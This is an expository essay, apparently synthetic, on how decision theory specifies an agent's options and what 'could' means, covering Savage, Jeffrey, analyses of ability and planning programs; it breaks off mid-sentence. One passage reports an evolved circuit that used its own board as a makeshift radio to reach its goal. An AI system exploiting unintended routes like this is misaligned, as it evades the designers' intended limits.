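# How an agent's options are identified, and what it means to say it "could" have acted otherwise

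## What an option set is and why decision theory needs one

In decision theory, an option is one of the alternatives that an agent's decision procedure compares, and an option set contains all the options in one decision problem. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act. It is usually a person, but economists also apply the theory to firms, and engineers use it to design machines. The theory is a method for ranking options based on what the agent believes and wants. The option set is an input to that method, so somebody has to specify it before the ranking can begin. In most textbook problems, the author lists the options at the start.

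Listing an agent's options involves a claim about ability. If the list includes both pushing a door and waiting beside it, then the agent could do either, and whichever it does, it could have done the other. Philosophers have long argued over that "could", mostly because it bears on free will and blame. Decision theory needs it for the more mundane reason that an option can only be best relative to a set of things the agent could do.

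### Acts, states and outcomes

Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) introduces the standard vocabulary with an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. These three options are the acts. The two states are that the egg is good and that it is rotten. A state describes whatever the agent is unsure of, completely in every respect that matters to the decision. Each act in each state leads to an outcome, such as a six-egg omelet, a five-egg omelet and a saucer to wash, or no omelet at all.

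Decision theory then adds two sets of numbers, credences and utilities. A credence is the agent's degree of belief in something, expressed as a probability. A utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and is usually determined using gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful.

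The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence in the state that produces it:

EU(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summing over all states s

Here f is an act, f(s) is its outcome in state s, u is the utility of the outcome, and P(s) is the agent's credence in s. According to orthodox decision theory, the agent should take the option with the highest total.

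### A robot at a door

A robot with a broken camera stands in front of a door. Its credence that the door is open is 0.3. If it pushes forward, it gets through if the door is open, which has a utility of 10, and hits the door if it is shut, which has a utility of −2. It can also wait for someone to come along, which has a utility of 2 either way. Pushing has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1.6. Waiting has an expected utility of 2, so the robot should wait.

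Now suppose there is a bell within reach. Ringing it is worth 9 if someone is in to answer, for which the robot's credence is 0.9, and −1 if nobody is. The two original states do not settle what ringing would lead to, so they need splitting. Savage makes the same move for a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg will ruin a six-egg omelet: the two states of the egg and the two answers to the culinary question make four states. The robot's four states, if the door and the occupants are independent of each other, look like this:

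| | Open, someone in (0.27) | Open, nobody in (0.03) | Shut, someone in (0.63) | Shut, nobody in (0.07) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push forward | 10 | 10 | −2 | −2 | 1.6 |
| Wait | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ring the bell | 9 | −1 | 9 | −1 | 8 |

The robot should now ring the bell. Its credence about the door, its preferences and its decision rule are unchanged, and only its list of options has grown. If an engineer had left the bell off that list, the robot would have kept standing there even though its reasoning was flawless.

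A list can also be too long. We could add a fourth row, "walk through the wall beside the door", with a utility of 10 in every column, since the robot ends up inside whatever the state of the door and the occupants. Its expected utility would be 10, which is higher than that of ringing, so the rule would recommend walking through the wall. The robot's low credence that it can perform the act would not lower this number, because that credence appears nowhere in the sum. We could sensibly replace the row with "try to walk through the wall", with a collision as the outcome, but that would change the list, and we would be using knowledge of robots and walls that the formula does not supply.

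*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) describes a similar case, in which a walker at a junction can turn left or right. If the list of options also includes lifting off into the sky, that option may well come out best, and decision theory would then predict or recommend it. But it seems wrong to call the walker irrational for staying on the ground.

The size of the list matters too. A finite list always contains at least one option that the agent ranks no lower than any other, as Savage proves from the assumption that preferences form a consistent ranking. An infinite list may contain no such option. In Savage's example, a person can choose any income strictly below $100,000 a year. If money were infinitely divisible, every income on the list would have a better one above it.

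### Savage's functions and Jeffrey's propositions

Savage argues that there is no point in counting two acts as different if they have the same outcome in every state. He therefore represents an option, or act, as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. For example, pushing forward is the function that assigns getting through to "open" and hitting the door to "shut". Thoma notes that tables with acts as rows and states as columns have been the standard way to write down a decision problem since Savage's book.

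This account explains what kind of thing an option is, but not which options an agent has. The omelet problem has two states and six possible outcomes, which makes 6 × 6 = 36 functions from states to outcomes, and only three of them are available to the cook. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility with a single credence function, but his proof requires preferences over every such function, including those the agent can't choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act whose outcome is a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody could choose that act, even in principle. Walking through the wall is also formally a function from states to outcomes, so somebody has to exclude it from the set of available acts.

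The main alternative goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who in 1965 did away with the separation between acts, states and outcomes. All three become propositions, meaning things that can be true or false, which one can picture as sets of possible worlds. An option, for Jeffrey, in *Decision*, is a proposition such as "the robot pushes forward", and to choose it is to decide to make it true. The value of a proposition A, which Jeffrey calls its desirability, is the agent's expectation of utility given that A is true:

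Des(A) = Σ Des(Aᵢ) · P(Aᵢ | A)

The Aᵢ are the different ways A could be true, and P(Aᵢ | A) is the credence in each given A. If pushing gives the robot no evidence about whether the door is open, the result for pushing is again 1.6.

The two formulas differ when the probability of a state depends on the act. Suppose the door may have a motion sensor, so the robot's credence that the door is open, given that the robot pushes forward, rises to 0.6. Jeffrey's formula uses this 0.6 directly, giving 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2. Savage's formula requires states whose probability does not depend on the act, so the modeller has to redefine the states, perhaps as "the door would open for a robot that pushed" and "the door would stay shut". Schwarz prefers Jeffrey's framework partly because it can account for such dependence directly.

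Jeffrey's framework leaves the list of options just as open. An agent's ranking covers every proposition it takes to be possible, whether or not it can do anything about it. Jeffrey points out that people prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that they cannot affect the weather. Skyrms (1990) observes that anyone applying the framework to a particular problem must still pick out a set of act-propositions, each of which the agent can make true if it chooses. The framework also does not reliably exclude acts the agent cannot perform, such as passing through a wall. That proposition drops out of the robot's ranking only if the robot is certain that it is false. If the robot gives it a credence of even one in a billion, it stays in the ranking, and the low credence does not reduce its value, because the formula calculates a proposition's value on the assumption that it is true.

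### When a ready-made list is enough

Schwarz grants that someone who treats decision theory as the abstract study of decision problems can perhaps ignore the question of what an agent's options are. Such a person takes a set of options as given, much as a geometer takes a set of points as given, and the theorems still hold.

Decision theory also needs an option set when it serves as a model of an agent. Schwarz distinguishes descriptive models, which explain and predict choices, from normative ones, which prescribe them. Both need the option set, as the robot example showed. An observer who knew all the robot's credences and utilities, but didn't know about the bell, could neither predict whether it would wait or ring nor advise it. Schwarz adds a constitutive reading, on which the theory helps to define what it is to have certain beliefs and desires. This reading depends on the option set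 less obviously, because the beliefs we can attribute to an agent from its behavior depend on what else it could have done. Suppose an observer knows the robot's utilities, sees it waiting, and tries to infer its beliefs. If pushing and waiting are its only options, its credence that the door is open can be at most 1/3. If it could also have rung the bell, its credence that anyone is in can be at most 0.3, or it would have rung.

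Savage acknowledged that he could offer little guidance on which options to consider. He read his axioms chiefly as a check on the consistency of his own decisions. Even that use relies on stipulated lists of options, since he tests whether someone prefers one act to another by asking which they would choose with "no other acts being available". Taken to its limit, his theory would have a person choose a single plan for the rest of their life, down to the smallest detail. He called this ridiculous, and thought such planning was beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess. People therefore work on small, manageable problems instead, but he wrote that he was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds". He thought the selection was a matter of judgment and experience, on which there is considerable agreement in practice.

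That agreement is probably why the gap has done so little harm in ordinary applications, but it is less help to someone who wants to write down the whole procedure. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) starts from the obvious procedure of calculating the expected utility of every available action and taking the best. Anna Salamon calls programs built on this plan could/would/should algorithms. The paper then says that identifying the available actions is harder than it looks, and sets the problem aside to work on how to evaluate actions once the set is given. It does warn about leaving the set to a designer's intuition, citing a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. A genetic algorithm that would have evolved an oscillating circuit in simulation was run on real hardware, where it used the tracks on its own circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals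 from nearby computers.

### What the agent can do and what it takes itself to be choosing

Any agent has two sets of options. Its objective options are the acts it can perform, whether or not it knows it can. Its subjective options are options as it represents them in its own reasoning, and expected utility applies to these.

Suppose the robot's door is open. Then pushing forward and walking through an open door are the same act under two descriptions, at least as Schwarz uses the terms. The robot can perform that act, so it is an objective option. But if the list the robot reasons with includes "walk through the open door", that entry has a value of 10 and beats ringing the bell, even though the robot thinks the door is probably shut. The entry must therefore describe the act without implying whether the door is open. Similarly, Schwarz argues that if someone buying a lottery ticket doesn't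 know it will lose, it would be wrong to represent the purchase as buying a losing ticket.

The actions on a robot's list of options may also differ from those it can actually perform. The list may leave out ringing a bell that the robot could ring but has never noticed. If a wheel seized overnight, the list may still include pushing forward even though the robot can no longer do it. Mullen (2018) treats this mismatch as a puzzle about what an option is, because an option should be available to the agent both objectively and subjectively.

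### Four questions

Producing and using an option set requires answering four questions. They are easy to confuse with one another, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to another.

1. Which acts are available? Walking through the wall is out and ringing the bell is in, but it takes some test of ability to say why. The test also has to cope with the robot's being a machine. If its program and its inputs already settle that it will ring, then there is exactly one thing it is going to do, and it is unclear in what sense it could have waited.

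2. How should the available acts be described? "Walk through the open door" includes a fact the robot does not know. "Do something" fails to separate pushing from ringing. David Lewis's proposal, that the options are the most detailed propositions an agent can make true at will, is one attempt to find the right level between them.

3. What would follow from each option? The robot's 0.9 is a credence about what happens if it rings, and it needs such a credence for every option, including those it will turn down. Decision theorists disagree about how to understand this "if". Evidential decision theory uses the credence in an outcome given the news that the agent takes the option, while causal decision theory uses the credence in the outcome on the supposition that the agent were to take it.

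4. How could the agent find its options? So far a human author has told the robot about the bell. A robot without that help would have to discover that it has an arm, that sending a certain signal moves it, and that pressing a button on a wall is a thing worth considering at all.

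## Choosing a test for what an agent could do

Any test of ability should count ringing the bell as something the robot at the door can do, and walking through the wall as something it can't. It should also help in cases where intuition is less firm. Ordinary usage doesn't give us such a test, because people use "can" in several senses. Schwarz mentions three that he thinks have no bearing on decision theory. In one sense, a pianist can play the piano even when there is no piano around. In another, someone with a prior commitment can't accept an invitation. In the third, nobody can do anything except what they actually do if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens.

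### One traveller, five option sets

The linguist Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, gives such senses a common structure. On her account "can" is always relative to a set of facts, which speakers usually leave unstated and the context supplies. If A is that set, then:

- it *must* be that p, in view of A, if p follows logically from A;
- it *can* be that p, in view of A, if p is compatible with A, so that p and everything in A could be true together.

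"Could" keeps the same meaning while the set of facts in view changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of Jane, who knows how to ride a bike but whose bike has been stolen. Whether she can ride it depends on whether those facts include the theft.

If we add a few details to Jane's situation, her option set is different for each sense of "can". She is at the station and wants to get home. The thief took her bike from the rack this afternoon, and she hasn't found out yet. A stranger's bike is there, unlocked. The last bus isn't running, and she has read the notice saying so. She could also walk. She will in fact take the stranger's bike.

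| Facts in view | Ride her own bike | Take the stranger's bike | Catch the bus | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her skills and physique | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Those, plus the circumstances at the station | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Those, plus the requirements of the law | No | No | No | Yes |
| The whole past and the laws of nature, if determinism is true | No | Yes | No | No |
| What she knows | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

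The third row has a logical problem. Suppose Jane rode to the station before dawn without lights, which is illegal. No possible situation contains both her actual past and perfect obedience to the law, so no action is compatible with the set of facts and laws, and Jane may not even walk. Everything also follows from a contradictory set, so she "must" do everything. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present Kratzer's solution, which is to split the set in two. The facts determine which situations to consider, and the law then ranks those situations by how well they obey it. Jane may walk because she walks in some of the best-ranked ones.

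Even with that repair, permission is the wrong test for what counts as an option. Jane is about to take the stranger's bike, and a model that excluded this option couldn't be used to predict the act or advise against it. The illegality belongs in the outcomes, where it can lower their utility. The last row describes how the choice looks to Jane, which affects her subjective options but not what she can do. The fourth row leaves her only one option, so there is nothing to compare.

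That leaves the first two rows, which correspond to the philosophical distinction between general and specific ability. A trained tennis player at the service line, with a racket and a ball, has the specific ability to serve. Miles from any court, the same player still has the general ability but not the specific one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes serving as an option for the player only in the first situation. Decision theory needs a test for specific ability, so it needs something like the second row.

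### Why compatibility lets in too much

The test in the second row still counts too many acts as things the agent could do. The philosopher Anthony Kenny gave two examples in 1975, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. In the first, a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in his life. The throw was compatible with his skills and circumstances, since it happened, but he doesn't have the ability to hit the bull. In the second, a person draws from a pack of cards, which we can assume is face down. She can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but she can't pick a red card on request, or a black one.

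The card example is a problem for any test that says a person can do something if there is at least one situation, compatible with the chosen facts, in which she does it. She can pick a card that is red or black, so there is such a situation in which she picks one. If the card in that situation is red, the test implies that she can pick a red card, and if it is black, that she can pick a black one. Either way, the test implies that she has an ability she lacks. Changing the set of facts will not help, because the argument works whichever facts are chosen.

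If a red card pays £10 and a black one pays nothing, "pick a red card" would enter the option set and rank above every other option, much as "walk through the wall" did for the robot.

In 1988, Mark Brown proposed using sets of situations instead of single ones. Roughly, a person can do something if she does it in every situation in at least one set. For example, one set contains all the ways that reaching for the top card might turn out. She draws a red or black card in all of them, but she does not draw a red card in all of them, so the proposal gives the right answers. It still needs a rule for which sets count. If they are the sets of ways that something *within her power* might turn out, the test relies on the notion it was meant to explain. Schwarz doubts that any choice of facts will work, since an act can be compatible with all of them without being under the agent's control.

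Leaving the choice of facts to context also raises a more practical worry. Two people talking about Jane can agree on whether the theft counts, but a robot alone in front of a door is not in a conversation, and what it can do there should not depend on one.

### What she would do if she chose

One way to bring in control is to make ability depend on the will. *Ifs and Cans* (Austin, 1956) recounts the version in the philosopher G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912). Moore could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, but he could not have run two miles in five minutes. He did neither, so the difference can't be that one of them happened. Moore suggested that "I could have" often simply means "I should have, if I had chosen". He would have walked the mile if he had chosen to, and this may be true even if the past had already determined that he wouldn't choose to.

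Philosophers now call this the conditional analysis and usually state it in terms of trying:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

To apply it, we take the possible situation most like the real one in which S tries to do A, and check whether S succeeds. The robot would ring the bell if it tried to, but would hit the wall if it tried to walk through it. Jane would walk home if she tried, but would find an empty space in the rack if she tried to ride her own bike. The analysis also gives the right answer about the cards, because if the player tried to pick a red card she might get a black one, so it isn't true that she would succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on David Lewis's account of such conditionals, it can be true that she would pick one colour or the other even if there is no colour of which it's true that she would pick it.

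Austin first attacks Moore's wording. An ordinary conditional, such as "If I run, I pant", implies that if I am not panting, I am not running, but it doesn't imply that I pant. "I can if I choose" implies that I can, but not that if I cannot, I do not choose to. Austin compares it to "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", which is true whether or not anyone wants a biscuit. He concludes that the "if" clause in "I could have if I had chosen" does not state a condition of the ability. But he grants that this doesn't refute the analysis in terms of trying, because a sentence with no "if" in it might still need one in its analysis. He gives a separate argument against that analysis in a footnote.

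### The missed putt

A golfer misses a very short putt and is furious, because he could have holed it. Austin insists that this claim is about conditions "as they precisely were". The golfer doesn't mean that he would have holed the putt in other conditions, or that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try. Further putts may even confirm that he could have holed that one. But on the conditional analysis he could not have, because of all the situations in which he tries, the one most like the real one is the real one itself, and there he missed.

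Defenders can reply that the golfer has the general ability to sink such putts but lacked the specific ability on this occasion. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, illustrate a drawback of this reply with an example in which someone tries to pick up a coin and it slips. If the reply is right, she was unable to pick it up then, and nobody ever fails at anything they had the specific ability to do. Austin anticipated the reasoning behind the reply, that something must have caused the miss and made success impossible. He attributed it to a modern belief that everything has an explanation, and held that in the ordinary sense of ability, someone can have an ability and still occasionally fail for no reason.

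A decision theorist can accept that the golfer was unable to hole the putt more easily than Austin could. If holing it is not an option, the golfer can still choose a stroke, and whether the ball drops is part of the outcome. The example is a bigger problem for the conditional analysis as an account of what people mean by "can" than as a test for an agent's options.

### Being unable to choose the act at all

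The other main objection is more serious for an option set, because it concerns acts the analysis wrongly includes. In a 1968 example recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keith Lehrer imagined someone being offered a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls. The person has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and is unable to touch one. But if he had chosen to take one, he would have taken it, because he could only have made that choice if he had been free of the aversion. So the conditional is true even though he lacks the ability.

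Vetter and Jaster call these cases averted attempts. Their main example is Betty, who is in a coma. If she tried to raise her arm, she would raise it, since she would have to be awake to try. Similarly, a person too frightened of spiders to try to touch one would touch it if they tried. Appealing to specific ability helped with the putt, but it doesn't help here, because Betty and the person afraid of spiders lack the specific ability too.

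Defenders have tried changing the part of the conditional that follows "if". Donald Davidson thought the mistake was using a verb of action there, since one can always ask whether the agent could have chosen or tried. In 1973 he suggested using beliefs and desires that would give the agent a reason for the act. The man with the aversion would eat a red candy if he wanted one and believed that this was a way of getting it. But his aversion stops him from wanting one, so the conditional is still true even though he lacks the ability.

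In 2017 Mandelkern and colleagues proposed instead that a person can do A if there is some *practically available* action such that, if she tries to do that action, she does A. Taking a red candy might be practically available to most people but not to Lehrer's man, which would give the right result. But they do not say what makes an action practically available, and the phrase looks like another way of saying that the person can do it.

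### When trying changes the ability

Philosophers working on dispositions, which are standing tendencies such as fragility, ran into a related problem. A natural test for whether a wire is live is whether it would conduct electricity if touched, but this fails when touching the wire would change whether it is live. Suppose a live wire has a safety device that would switch it off the moment anyone touched it. The wire would fail the test despite being live. Likewise, a dead wire would pass if it had a device that would switch it on when touched. Philosophers call such dispositions finkish.

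Agents can have finkish abilities too. Suppose the robot's arm works, but a cut-out in the building disconnects it as soon as the robot sends the command to ring the bell. In a second building, the robot's arm has no power, but the same command switches the power on. By the conditional analysis, the first robot can't ring the bell and the second can. For anyone interested in the condition of the arms, this is the wrong way round, because only the first arm works before the command is sent.

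However, the conditional seems to give the right answers in both buildings when it is used to list options. Ringing is a useless option for the first robot, because choosing it will never lead to a ring. The second robot would succeed every time it chose to ring. Finkish cases therefore count against the conditional analysis as an account of an agent's standing powers, but they are little evidence that it produces a bad option set.

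### Abilities as dispositions

Some philosophers, including Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin, concluded that the problem was the conditional, not the link between ability and the will. They define ability directly as a kind of disposition. In Fara's version (2008), someone has the ability to do A in certain circumstances if and only if she is disposed to do A when she tries to in those circumstances.

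The advantage of treating abilities as dispositions is that a disposition can remain when something stops it from showing. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, though it would not break if someone struck it. Similarly, someone who can do handstands keeps that ability on a shaky boat, though she would fall over if she tried one there, and a good golfer keeps the ability to sink short putts when he misses one.

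Averted attempts remain difficult. Fara replies that a thing has no disposition to respond to circumstances it cannot be in. A rubber ball nailed to a wall cannot drop, so on his view it has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Likewise, Betty cannot try to raise her arm, so she has no disposition to raise it when she tries. The philosopher Randolph Clarke objects that nailing a ball to a wall should not take away its bounciness, any more than putting salt in an unbreakable container should make the salt insoluble. Vetter and Jaster agree, and point out that if Fara were right, hardly any disposition would depend only on what the object itself is like.

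For Vihvelin, whether Betty is able to raise her arm depends on how the coma works. If it has damaged the mechanism that leads from trying to moving, she has lost the disposition and with it the ability. If the mechanism is intact and the coma only prevents her from trying, the answer depends on context. In one sense she is able to raise her arm but unable to try. In another she is unable to raise it, because that ability is a bundle of dispositions that includes forming intentions in response to desires and reasoning about what to do.

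Vetter and Jaster think this only moves the problem. They imagine a coma that prevents Betty from having any mental states but leaves intact every mechanism that would take her from one state to another. She still has all the dispositions relevant to adding 279 and 315 in her head, but in a clear sense she can't do the sum. They conclude that an ability requires being able to start the process, whereas a disposition can exist in something that will never receive any input. This seems right, and being able to start the process is the part of ability that an option set depends on most, because an act that an agent can't initiate is no use to it as an option.

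They also argue that the definition leaves out genuine abilities. Usain Bolt has the ability to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but he almost always fails when he tries, and a disposition has to produce its result more reliably than that. Even a great poet can't reliably produce a great poem by trying. A rival proposal drops trying and defines an ability as a disposition to do a thing successfully whenever one does it. This is far too easy to satisfy. Anyone who ran 100 metres in under five seconds would have done so successfully, so the proposal implies that everyone has the ability to do it.

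Romy Jaster's own account (2020) replaces the disposition with a success rate. Someone has an ability if she performs the act in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. This handles the golfer well. For the person with the spider phobia, the answer depends on whether situations in which she intends to touch the spider count as relevant.

Clarke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also objects that if something outside my control would stop me from acting, then whether I exercise my capacity is not up to me, however sound the capacity is. A defender can reply that the dispositional account is about general ability. That may rescue it as a theory of general ability, but the defender then concedes that it won't identify an agent's options. For example, the arm of the robot with the cut-out keeps its disposition to ring the bell when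 the robot tries, but the bell will never ring.

Other philosophers have started from something closer to an option. In an account published after his death, Lewis held that someone can do A if some basic action would constitute doing A and there is no obstacle to performing it. He only began to explain what counts as an obstacle. John Maier treats options, the acts open to an agent at a time, as fundamental and explains general abilities as patterns of options. This may be the right order of explanation, but it doesn't help someone find out what the options are.

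### Schwarz's test

Schwarz begins by noting that someone who falls out of a helicopter will fall to the ground whatever her state of mind, while someone who reaches a fork in a path will go left or right depending on what she believes and wants. This suggests a first attempt at a test, on which an agent can do something if some variation in her psychological state would result in her doing it.

This test counts too many things as options. One variation of a person's psychological state has her believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so the test implies that she can believe it. But she can't adopt the belief by deciding to.

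To exclude such cases, Schwarz adds decisions. He assumes that in rational behaviour beliefs and desires never cause an act directly. They cause a decision, and the decision causes the act. The test then has two steps:

1. A decision is available to an agent if some possible variation in her beliefs and desires would lead to it.
2. An agent can do A if some available decision would bring it about that she does A.

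At the fork, a hiker who wanted to see the lake would decide to go left, and one who wanted to get home early would decide to go right. Both decisions are available and each would take her down the corresponding path, so she can do either. The falling passenger may decide all sorts of things, but no decision would keep her in the air. As for Sydney, changing someone's beliefs and desires could certainly change what she decides, but none of those decisions would produce the belief. (If she could hire a hypnotist the answer might be different, and that seems fair, since the belief would then be something she could bring about.)

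The test requires no special kind of freedom, so it applies to the robot as well. If we raise the utility of ringing or lower the utility of waiting, the robot will decide to ring, and the bell will ring. No change to its credences and utilities will get it through the wall. In the building with the cut-out, the decision to ring is available but doesn't make the bell ring, so the robot can't ring the bell there.

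Schwarz's test resembles Mandelkern and colleagues' in that both depend on whether there is *some* suitable thing the agent might decide or try, but only Schwarz explains what "available" means. Unlike the conditional analysis, his test doesn't require the decision that would bring about A to be a decision *to do* A. This matters for the golfer, who decided on a particular stroke and missed. If he had believed the green to be slightly faster, he would have decided on a softer stroke, and perhaps the ball would have gone in. If so, he could have holed the putt in exactly the same conditions, as Austin insisted. But if his hands twitched between the decision and the stroke, in a way that would have spoiled any stroke he decided on, he could not have holed it.

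The same feature has a less welcome result. If the top card of the pack is red, the player would pick a red card if she decided to take the top one, so by Schwarz's test she can pick a red card. Kenny would deny that she can. Schwarz can accept this result because the test is only meant to find her objective options, but that leaves open how to describe the act when she doesn't know the card's colour.

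Schwarz doesn't claim that the test is complete. If chance plays a part at either step, there may be no fact about which decision certain beliefs and desires would lead to, or about which act a decision would lead to. The result also depends on how we read the conditionals. If we suppose that Betty wants to raise her arm and infer that she must have woken up earlier, we are reasoning backwards from an event to its causes. Schwarz thinks we should probably exclude such "backtracking" and hold the earlier facts fixed while varying her beliefs and desires.

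### Which variations count?

The test now depends on what counts as a "possible variation". In another footnote, Schwarz asks whether wanting to touch the spider on the wall is a possible variation of the desires of someone with severe arachnophobia, and he leaves the question open. Lehrer's candy example raised the same difficulty for Moore.

If any variation counts, we may imagine her with a strong desire to touch the spider and no fear of it. She would then decide to touch it, and that decision would lead her to touch it. Schwarz's test therefore implies that she can touch the spider, so Lehrer's objection applies to it as it did to the conditional analysis. For the same reason, the test implies that comatose Betty can do her sum, if giving her some beliefs and desires counts as a variation. If only variations that the agent is *able* to undergo count, the test uses the notion of ability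 to define ability.

A more promising approach is to keep the phobia fixed and vary everything else. We could imagine someone offering her a million pounds, or the spider being about to bite her child. If some such change would lead her to decide to touch the spider, touching it is an option she strongly dislikes, and if none would, it isn't an option. This test has the advantage of needing no prior notion of what she is able to want. But we have to separate the phobia from her desires, and a phobia looks at least partly like a very strong desire to be somewhere else.

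Where that line goes can determine whether the robot counts as able to do something. Suppose its designers want it never to ring the bell at night. They could write a utility of minus 1,000 for ringing at night into its memory, or add a filter that stops it from forming the decision to ring at night. On an ordinary night the two designs would behave the same way. By Schwarz's test, the first robot can ring at night, because a change in its utilities would make it do so, but the second can't. We can read a robot's program to see which design it has, but with a frightened person it's unclear that there is a definite fact of this kind.

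The uncertainty often makes no difference to decision theory. If a person's terror already gives touching the spider a very low utility, the theory will recommend leaving it alone whether or not touching it is on her list of options. The uncertainty matters when touching the spider would rank highest if it were on the list. For example, the spider might be on her child, and she might want more than anything to brush it off but be unable to bring herself to decide to. According to the theory, she is irrational if brushing it off is one of her options, but did the best she could if it isn't. Schwarz's test can't settle which is true until someone specifies which of her desires may vary.

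### The tests compared

The agent does not perform the act in any of the four cases below. A good golfer has just missed a short putt, a person with a severe phobia of spiders is looking at one, the robot is in the building with the cut-out that disconnects its arm, and someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia considers believing at will that the capital is Sydney.

| Test | Hole the putt | Touch the spider | Ring the bell | Believe it is Sydney |
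|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible with the agent's general skills | Yes | Yes, if only physical skills count | Yes | Yes, since people can hold false beliefs |
| Compatible with present circumstances as well | Yes | Yes, unless the phobia is one of the circumstances | No | Yes, for the same reason |
| Compatible with the whole past and the laws of nature, if determinism is true | No | No | No | No |
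| Conditional analysis | No, because he tried and missed | Yes | No | No |
| Dispositional account | Yes | Fara: no. Vihvelin: depends on context | Yes | No |
| Schwarz's available decisions | Yes, if a different stroke he might have decided on would have gone in | Depends on which desires may vary | No | No |

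## Saying "could" of an agent whose choice is already determined

Suppose the robot at the door runs a short deterministic program. It calculates the expected utility of each entry on its list, gets 1.6 for pushing, 2 for waiting and 8 for ringing the bell, and returns the entry with the highest number. With this code and these inputs, the program can return only "ring". But to choose ringing, it had to work out what waiting would lead to, so it had to treat waiting as an open option even though it was never going to wait.

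Under Schwarz's test, the robot could have waited, because it would have waited if its utilities had been different. But that test is for an observer to apply. While the robot deliberates, it has one set of utilities and compares three acts, and it is unclear what "could" means in that comparison.

### A label in a search

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, explains "could" using the simplest planning programs. A programmer gives such a planner a starting state, a goal state and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. In a method called forward chaining, the planner keeps a collection of states that it has found a way to reach from the start. It applies the actions to these states and adds the results to the collection. If the goal state is added, the planner has found a plan. Yudkowsky suggests that human brains instinctively do something similar, and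 that "I could get there" is what it feels like to have put a state in this collection.

His example is a drive from San Jose to San Francisco and on to Berkeley. We can turn it into a choice by giving the traveller utilities of 0 for staying in San Jose, 4 for stopping in San Francisco and 7 for going on to Berkeley, and having the planner compare the three.

| Step | What the planner does | States with the label "reachable" |
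|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts from where the traveller is | San Jose |
| 2 | Finds the drive from San Jose to San Francisco | San Jose, San Francisco |
| 3 | Finds the drive from San Francisco to Berkeley and joins the two drives into a route | San Jose, San Francisco, Berkeley |
| 4 | Compares 0, 4 and 7, and returns the route to Berkeley | San Jose, San Francisco, Berkeley |

The car stays parked throughout. At the end of step 3, all three places have the same label, and the planner has not yet compared them. The code and the utilities already determine that it will return the route to Berkeley, but it cannot skip to that answer. As Yudkowsky points out, nobody can save computing time by writing a decision procedure that directly outputs the only action it can output, because the procedure's purpose is to identify that action.

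Whether the planner labels a place reachable depends on how it labels actions. San Francisco is reachable because the drive is available and ends there. You can break a window because you can throw a rock and the rock would break it. The planner labels the actions themselves reachable from the outset, without deriving this from anything, since otherwise it would have nothing to search through.

On this account, a person can truthfully say "I could jump off that cliff" even when it is physically impossible that they will, though Yudkowsky thinks the sentence is clearer with "if I wanted" added. The sentence is true because the person's planning includes jumping among the available actions, and the jump is impossible because their brain will never select it. Determinism seems to contradict the sentence because people hear determinism as "all actions except one are impossible" and mistake a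 label from their own planning for a feature of the world. He compares this to a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. The coin is already heads or tails, and the probability of 1/2 describes the observer's uncertainty. Similarly, he doubts that any arrangement of particles corresponds to there being three apples on a table where there *could* have been four.

He also distinguishes this "could" from the one that expresses uncertainty. "I could have a heart attack at any time" means that a heart attack has some probability, while "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" means that the speaker can bring one on at will, which nobody can do. The two senses are easy to confuse because people who are still deliberating are usually uncertain what they will do.

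A later post, *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”*, which its author published without endorsing it, tries to explain "could" entirely by that uncertainty. Suppose a decision program contained a subroutine that announced its choice in advance. A programmer could make the program call the subroutine and then do something else, which would make the announcement false. The post concludes that decision programs cannot in general know their own choices beforehand, and that "could" means nothing more than this ignorance. A commenter replied that the result rules out a method that works for all programs, but that many particular programs are easy to predict. The robot's program is one of them. If the robot's ability to wait consisted in not knowing what its program will return, it would lose that ability once it worked out that it was going to ring. Ignorance also gives no reason to treat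 waiting differently from a heart attack.

### Why build an agent that compares alternatives?

In 2009 Anna Salamon asked why anyone would build an agent that considers alternatives, since rivers and thermostats change the world without doing so. She defined a could/would/should algorithm as one that has a list of actions labelled as ones it "could" take and, for each action, an expected payoff labelled as what "would" happen if it took it. The algorithm searches the list for the highest payoff and then triggers that action. She notes that one can build such an algorithm around any made-up list of actions and payoffs. For example, a robot's list might include "walk through the wall" with a payoff of 10, even though the robot can't do it.

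Salamon set out what puzzled her in four pieces:

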